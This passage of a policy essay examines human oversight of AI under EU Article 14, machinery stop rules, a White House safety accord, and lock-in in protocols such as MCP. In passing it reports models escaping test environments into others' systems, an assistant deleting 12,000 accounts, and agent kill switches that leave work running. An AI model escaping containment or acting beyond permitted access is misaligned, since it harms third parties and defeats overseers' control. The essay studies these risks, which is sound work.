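The draft on human oversight was originally part of prEN 18229-1, and the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, still placed it there in December 2025. By March 2026, the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) record from ISS, Serbia's standards institute, listed a separate Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. Part 3 now covers human oversight alone and Part 1 covers only logging, as iTeh's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows. Following Part 1 would therefore not help a provider meet Article 14.

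DIN, Germany's standards body, published Part 3 as a draft on 7 August 2026 and held a public enquiry until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft doesn't yet give anyone a presumption of conformity.

Its table of contents, also from DIN, suggests a more practical document than the law. It lists separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving to a safe state. Other clauses cover reaction times, overloaded overseers and testing for automation bias. For biometric identification, one clause covers technical means of blocking matches that nobody has reviewed, so the software would enforce the one review the law requires.

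The draft sorts oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. It has no separate category for approval before an action. Another clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, as it was at the lowest levels of 4D/RCS. This clause could matter more than any other, because a strict version will force providers to slow some systems down or limit what they do, while a loose one would let them replace a stop control with a log that someone reads the next day.

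### Stop controls on machines

Machine builders have worked with stop controls like the one in clause 4(e) for decades. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that the stop override the machine's other functions in every mode. The machine must then stay stopped until someone resets the control, and the reset must not restart the machine. Depending on the hazard, the machine either loses power immediately or brakes under power first.

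The standard also sets a minimum reliability for the stop function, performance level c, which allows fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours. A company that runs 500 grocery robots for 2,000 hours each per year, or a million hours in total, should expect fewer than three such failures a year. This requirement for the equipment is testable, but it doesn't cover whether anyone will press the button in time.

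The European Union has similar rules in its Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. The regulation requires most machines to have an emergency stop that works at all times and halts the dangerous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". Builders can omit the stop on hand-held machines, or where it wouldn't reduce the risk.

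Two other rules in the regulation would have changed designs described earlier. Where a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls. An operator at any position can therefore stop the machine, whereas JAUS gives control to whoever has the highest authority code. The regulation also treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards and "not a substitute for them", so having an emergency stop doesn't justify leaving out a guard.

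Microsoft's kill switch for software agents would fail by these standards, since it can leave the agent running or hand its unfinished steps to a substitute. (The Machinery Regulation requires stop controls to halt related equipment too, if its continued operation could be dangerous.)

For machines that move by themselves, the regulation adds a "supervisory function". This function must let a supervisor receive information from the machine remotely, as the automation company HMS Networks explains in its guide for manufacturers. The supervisor can also use it to stop or start the machine or send it to a safe position, but not to drive it otherwise. If the function isn't active, the machine must not be able to operate.

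The Machinery Regulation has one of the firmest oversight requirements in these texts. Under it, a grocery robot would have to stop if the supervisory function failed, whereas a 4D/RCS vehicle could continue for hours without contact. However, the requirement applies only "where relevant", and the function can be active without anyone paying attention.

The regulation excludes weapons and machinery specially designed for military or police use. It also excludes most road vehicles, which have separate requirements under UN driving rules. The AI Act excludes military systems too, so neither law covers the combat drones that use A-GRA.

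The Digital Omnibus limits the AI Act's direct application to machinery and requires the Commission to add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, builders can rely on those written for the AI Act, so the draft standard on human oversight could also apply to robots.

### Two international documents on control and oversight

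ISO and IEC have written two documents on the same subject, and neither is an EU harmonised standard. ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, covers controllability, meaning whether someone can observe an AI system's state, change it and take over control. It also includes ways to verify this. If the grocery robot's builder had promised that control would pass to the operator within two seconds, a tester could check whether it does. But the document is a general framework, so the builder or buyer still has to set the two-second limit.

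ISO/IEC 42105, still a draft in 2025, covers human oversight. Its title describes it as guidance, which normally contains recommendations rather than requirements. It could help Anna's provider plan training and divide responsibilities, but it would give a tester little to pass or fail. TS 8200 is closer to a testable specification, although it mostly tests whether a person *could* take control. Both apply to AI systems in general, and their use is voluntary.

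### Can people do what Article 14 requires?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement, some require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and others require human input to be "meaningful". Green concludes that the evidence contradicts the policies' shared assumption that people can perform this oversight.

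In earlier experiments by Green and Yiling Chen, people predicted outcomes such as whether a defendant would fail to return to court. Even when they could see an algorithm's risk scores, they made worse predictions than the algorithm alone. They also couldn't reliably judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own. An official who can't tell an accurate score from an inaccurate one will overrule the algorithm in the wrong cases.

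Green's second argument is that a government can defend a poor algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. Oversight can therefore make it easier to adopt systems that nobody should use.

The post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* goes further and claims there is "no evidence that it actually works". This claim is too strong, since participants in Yan's experiment who had to approve every action blocked most of the unrequested ones.

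Defenders of Article 14 can reply that the Act requires oversight in addition to meeting its rules on data, accuracy and robustness, so a provider can't substitute a human overseer for a working system. Green's evidence also comes mostly from people judging uncertain predictions. Pressing a stop button on seeing a robot roll towards a child is a different task, and often an easier one. Article 14 also recognises automation bias, which many earlier policies ignored.

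But being aware of a bias doesn't remove it, and clause 4(b) requires only that the system help people to "remain aware". So the reply depends on how authorities test oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. Claude Code's old permission prompts would have passed a checklist, because they appeared before each action and had a button for refusing. An experiment like Anthropic's would have shown that people rarely refused dangerous commands.

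Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews the decision. He doesn't propose removing people. The AI Act requires part of this. Public bodies must describe their oversight measures in an impact assessment before they use many high-risk systems, but they don't have to show that the measures work. The final standard would meet much of Green's objection if its clause on testing for automation bias sets a pass mark.

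### Should private bodies set the thresholds?

A committee would set that pass mark, which worried Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) argued that much of the Act's real rule-making would happen in CEN and CENELEC, private organisations with little experience of fundamental rights. Consumer groups and other outsiders find it hard to take part in the organisations' work, and the European Parliament cannot veto the standards they write.

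Technical-sounding decisions about how quickly an overseer must react, or whether real-time intervention is feasible, also determine how many people a company has to employ and how much harm is acceptable before they act. The proposals can also be expensive to read. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the English draft on human oversight.

The usual reply is that harmonised standards are voluntary and that public authorities keep control, since the Commission writes the request, assesses the result and can adopt its own specifications if the standards fall short. Anyone with the time can comment on a draft through a national body. In 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had to give the public access to harmonised standards on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law.

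Legislators postponed Article 14 partly to wait for standards, which weakens the argument that the standards are voluntary. If providers could easily comply without them, a 16-month delay for hiring systems would have been harder to justify. The standards committees' engineering knowledge is still valuable, and few legislators could specify a safe-state transition. It would be sensible for engineers to write the functional requirements and for public officials to set the limits on workload and acceptable harm. The Commission already has to publish guidelines on applying Article 14, and it could propose those limits there, where anyone can read them for free.

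### How far do these rules reach language model agents?

The AI Act classifies a system mainly by its intended use, not by how autonomous it is. Anna's hiring program is high-risk whether it is a simple scoring formula or an agent that reads CVs and writes emails. But her assistant with access to the customer database isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 14's human oversight requirements wouldn't apply even if it deleted 12,000 accounts. The other main way for a system to count as high-risk is as a safety component, but the Digital Omnibus excludes AI that only provides user assistance or convenience from that definition.

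This is awkward for general-purpose agents. If Anna tells her ordinary assistant to screen applicants, she may have changed its intended purpose and become its legal provider. She would then be responsible for designing oversight into the software, even though she can't change it.

Where Article 14 does apply to an agent, it might require more than its wording suggests. Anna can't "reverse" an email containing an applicant's private medical details once it has gone to the wrong person. For such actions, making the agent wait for approval may be the only practical way to give her the power in clause 4(d). No court has ruled on this, and the words "as appropriate and proportionate" leave providers room to disagree.

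The Digital Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes that show which technologies an assessment body is competent to examine. Agentic AI shares its code with other "emerging AI technologies", and the code adds no oversight requirement. In the United States, NIST's agent initiative hasn't set binding rules either.

### What the White House accord adds

President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. (The administration uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain.) According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

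- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and ensure that it doesn't break into computer systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

These controls operate inside the companies that make the models. They don't let Anna approve or stop what her assistant does, but they cover a risk she couldn't manage herself. When models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got out of their test environments, the people whose systems they entered weren't the models' users and had no stop button.

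The accord also shifts attention from the individual overseer to the institution, as Green recommends. But its highest layer is the company's own board, while Green wanted a public decision based on evidence.

The accord creates no legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They could therefore hire auditors a month before setting the standards for the audits. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work.

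Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the audit promise a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assessments, so it would benefit from stricter rules on who may do this work. But the 737 MAX case gives her concern some support. An auditor that an AI company chooses and pays could face pressure like that on Boeing's own certification staff, and the accord gives no regulator the power to reject a weak audit.

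## Why do early design choices persist, and when do they change?

Article 14 will start to apply to hiring programs in December 2027, about three years after the first version of MCP made approval of tool calls a recommendation. By then, many more companies will have built on that wording. Economists call it lock-in when an early choice persists because changing it costs more than keeping it, even though a better option exists. If MCP's optional approval step is locked in, it gets harder to change each year, but if MCP's maintainers just left a requirement out, any builder can add the step at any time.

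### The typewriter keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the typewriter. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the QWERTY layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose machine jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams, and the arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. By the 1890s, other mechanisms had removed the reason for the layout, yet makers of rival machines were switching to it.

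QWERTY's lead had been small, with probably not much more than 5,000 machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. David gives three reasons why it was enough:

- A typewriter is useful only with a typist who knows its layout, so the two have to match.
- Every new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more attractive to employers, and every new machine made the training more worthwhile.
- Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists couldn't easily relearn a layout. The machines therefore adapted to the typists.

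Interface standards have the same need for matching parts, such as the grocery robot and its operator's console.

### How early adopters can tip a market

The economist Brian Arthur modeled this kind of story. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), a forerunner of his better-known 1989 article, he assumes that a technology can become more useful as more people adopt it. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) reprints a numerical example from the 1989 article.

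Suppose design A is a robot protocol without approval messages. Design B has them, which makes it harder to set up but more valuable once many firms share consoles and trained operators. Arthur's numbers then give the benefit to each firm:

| Firms already using the design | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Benefit of B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

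The first firm chooses A because A gives it 10 and B would give it 4. Each firm that chooses A makes it slightly more attractive to the next. Every firm makes the best choice it can at the time, but after 100 firms have chosen A, each gets 20, when they would have got 34 each if they had all chosen B.

Correcting the outcome also gets more expensive. Someone who wanted B to win could pay each new firm just enough to make up the difference. At the start, this would cost 63 units over the first 20 firms, after which B would attract firms without payments. Once 100 firms use A, it would cost about 435 units over 54 firms. Arthur concludes that a small subsidy for the losing technology achieves nothing, while a large one can drive out the winner.

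In his fuller model, half the adopters naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. If one technology happens to get far enough ahead, even adopters who prefer the other one choose it. But if the benefits of popularity level off, the two can share the market.

### Is harmful lock-in real?

The keyboard example is weaker than it seems. David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak and a colleague, paid for itself within ten days. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found that Dvorak had supervised the Navy study, which they considered rigged. In an earlier paper, *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they had found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, also concludes that the layout and its foreign variants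 suited their users' needs well.

Liebowitz and Margolis object more generally that Arthur's example assumes adopters can't see ahead and nobody owns B. An owner could spend 63 units on early discounts, because 100 firms would eventually gain 1,400 units from using B instead of A. The example also requires the design that starts out worse to improve faster.

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three kinds of persistence. The first is harmless, and the second is regrettable but was impossible to foresee. Only the third, where people could feasibly have done better, counts as a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis consider such lock-ins "rare or nonexistent" in markets. In their account of the video recorder market, Sony's Beta format had a two-year head start but lost to VHS, which offered longer recordings. David replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical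 economics'* that critics had misjudged what the theory implies for policy.

The objection is persuasive about keyboards but less so about oversight. B's owner can recover the discounts because B's customers receive the benefits, but much of the benefit of an approval step goes to people who aren't customers, such as a job applicant or a pedestrian near a robot. Liebowitz and Margolis are less confident about law, where nobody can easily get rich by supplying a better rule. Standards committees are probably somewhere between a market and a legislature.

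### The security check missing from internet routing

Internet routing is a better-measured case. The internet's many separate networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), first published in 1989, to tell each other which addresses they can reach. BGP has no built-in way to check these announcements (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025, *ru-RPKI-ready*). A network can therefore announce a bank's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, and receive traffic meant for the bank. Attackers have stolen cryptocurrency this way.

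*RPKI is coming of age* (Chung, Aben and colleagues, 2019) reports that engineers began developing a repair, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), in 2008 and that deployment started in 2011. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce the block, and other networks filter out announcements that contradict the record. They still accept announcements that have no record, so signed and unsigned routes can coexist.

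Early and recent figures on signing come from the Internet Society's *Is RPKI ready to ROA?* (2015), Madory and Snijders's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024), APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) and Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026). Some count addresses and others count routes, and a route can cover few or many addresses, so the table shows a trend rather than a single series.

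| Date | Share with a signed record | What was counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 6% | IPv4 addresses | Internet Society |
| 2019 | About 17–21% | IPv4 addresses, calculated from later growth | Gouda and colleagues |
| Early 2022 | About a third | Routes | Madory and Snijders |
| May 2024 | Just over 50% | IPv4 routes | Madory and Snijders |
| April 2025 | 55.8% | IPv4 routes | Gouda and colleagues |
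| February 2026 | 60.3% | IPv4 routes that pass the check | APNIC |
| June 2026 | 67.4% | IPv4 and newer IPv6 routes | Ipregistry |

RPKI took 13 years from its first deployment to cover half of IPv4 routes with signed records. Filtering routes against those records is further behind, with only 26.6% of APNIC's internet measurement points supporting it in February 2026. Signing takes little effort and carries little risk, but a network that filters can lose legitimate traffic if somebody else's record is wrong. *Learning to Identify Conflicts in RPKI* (2025) identifies fear of this loss as the main obstacle to filtering.

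### What made network operators adopt it?

Large networks made signing addresses worthwhile by filtering routes. *RPKI* (2024) dates this change to 2018, when the regional bodies that allocate addresses began promoting the system and Cloudflare, a large network company, announced full support for filtering. By spring 2024, all but one of the largest backbone networks rejected routes that failed the check. Madory and Snijders had earlier estimated that failing it reduces a route's spread by half to two-thirds. A network that signed its addresses therefore got real protection even though most networks weren't filtering.

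Other organisations pressed network operators to sign records for their routes, or made signing easier. Gouda and colleagues report that some cloud companies require customers to sign, and they think training and simpler tools helped in Europe and Latin America. Internet providers had signed records for 79% of their routes, compared with 21% for government networks, which have less at stake in routing.

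A single organisation can raise coverage quickly. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that China's national registry began publishing records for the country's main providers in April 2026, and that coverage rose from 4% to 81% within months. This is the clearest evidence of what caused an increase, because the registry itself created the records. The other explanations rest mostly on engineers' accounts and comparisons between regions.

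Failures were also easy to notice, including failures of the repair. In January 2024, a hacker logged in to Orange España's registry account with the password "ripeadmin" and altered its records so that many of its genuine routes failed the check. The attack worked only because so many networks were rejecting routes that failed. Madory and Snijders found that one route's reach dropped to less than 20%.

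Several networks signed nearly all their addresses and later let their coverage collapse. Signing is also an incomplete fix, because it allows checks on which network a route starts from but not on the path it takes. Newer records for checking paths covered only 556 networks at the end of 2025, up from 87 a year earlier, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026).

### Four tests for a missing oversight feature

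The routing case suggests four questions to ask about oversight:

- Who pays for the change, and who benefits? Networks signed first because this protected their own addresses at little cost. An approval step is more like filtering, since the builder pays for the operator and the delays while strangers get much of the protection.
- Can old and new versions work together? A network could sign without waiting for anyone else. If a new robot stops at every kerb because old consoles can't answer its requests, its builder has a reason to leave approval out.
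- Can one party force the change? China's registry could. For oversight, this might be a military buyer, a regulator or a large cloud company.
- Are failures visible? Engineers notice when a service goes offline. But a careless approval and a careful one can look identical in a log.

These tests come mainly from one history, so they are better for finding obstacles to change than for predicting when it will happen. The table applies them to four early choices about human oversight.

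| Early choice | Who pays for a change? | Can old and new work together? | Can one party force it? | Are failures visible? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4D/RCS: an operator interface at every control node | The builder or the military buyer | Yes | Yes, a buyer can by contract | Mostly when someone needs a missing interface | Became optional by 2002, then probably disappeared with the architecture |
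| J3016: Level 3 assumes a user who is ready to take over | Carmakers, and lawmakers if the levels change | Yes, if a regulation adds duties without changing the levels | Yes, a regulator can for the cars it approves | Yes, in crashes | Persisted in J3016; UN Regulation 157 repaired it for the cars it covers |
| FIPA: no standard way for an owner to stop an agent | Platform developers | Partly, since a private stop command works only on some platforms | No | Unclear | Disappeared with the standard |
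| MCP: approval of tool calls is only recommended | Application developers, and users in time | Yes for an application's own prompt; a server's question needs a client that supports it | Only in part, since the maintainers control the text but not the products | Partly, since the owner sees lost data but the messages look normal | Persisted for tool calls; repaired for server questions, which users must be able to decline |

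The outcome for 4D/RCS is the least certain. The US Air Force and Navy now back other architectures, but contractors may still use its ideas. Its wording changed within three years, so it is hard to call this lock-in.

### Lock-in or omission?

Lock-in and omission can look alike because both can leave a system without oversight years later. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a single builder could add the oversight now without anyone else's cooperation, which suggests omission.

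Human approval of MCP tool calls was possible, as Claude Code's original prompts showed, and MCP's design would have let Anthropic keep those prompts. MCP's lack of an approval requirement is therefore an omission. 4D/RCS has a similar omission, because it doesn't require its operator interface even though a builder could attach one to any node.

Questions from a server are different because the server's developer can't fix the problem alone if Anna's client can't display "Delete 12,000 accounts?". The server and client have to match, much as a typewriter's keyboard had to match the one typists had learned. This is a milder case, since developers can update a client far more easily than a typist can relearn a keyboard. FIPA had a similar problem with JADE's private command for killing agents.

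J3016 is the closest of the four to lock-in. Some laws refer to its numbered levels, so SAE International could change what those laws cover by making Level 3 require proof that drivers can take over in time. Regulation 157 avoids this by adding checks while keeping the levels unchanged, much as RPKI added a check to BGP without replacing it.

People fill an omission when they have a reason to, such as a buyer's request for an approval step or a rule that every MCP application must offer one. When a feature works only if different products support it, a large company usually has to act first. A big database host could refuse bulk deletions from any client that can't ask its user a question, much as the backbone networks refuse bad routes. The host would risk losing customers who use older clients, and a similar fear still keeps many networks from refusing bad routes.
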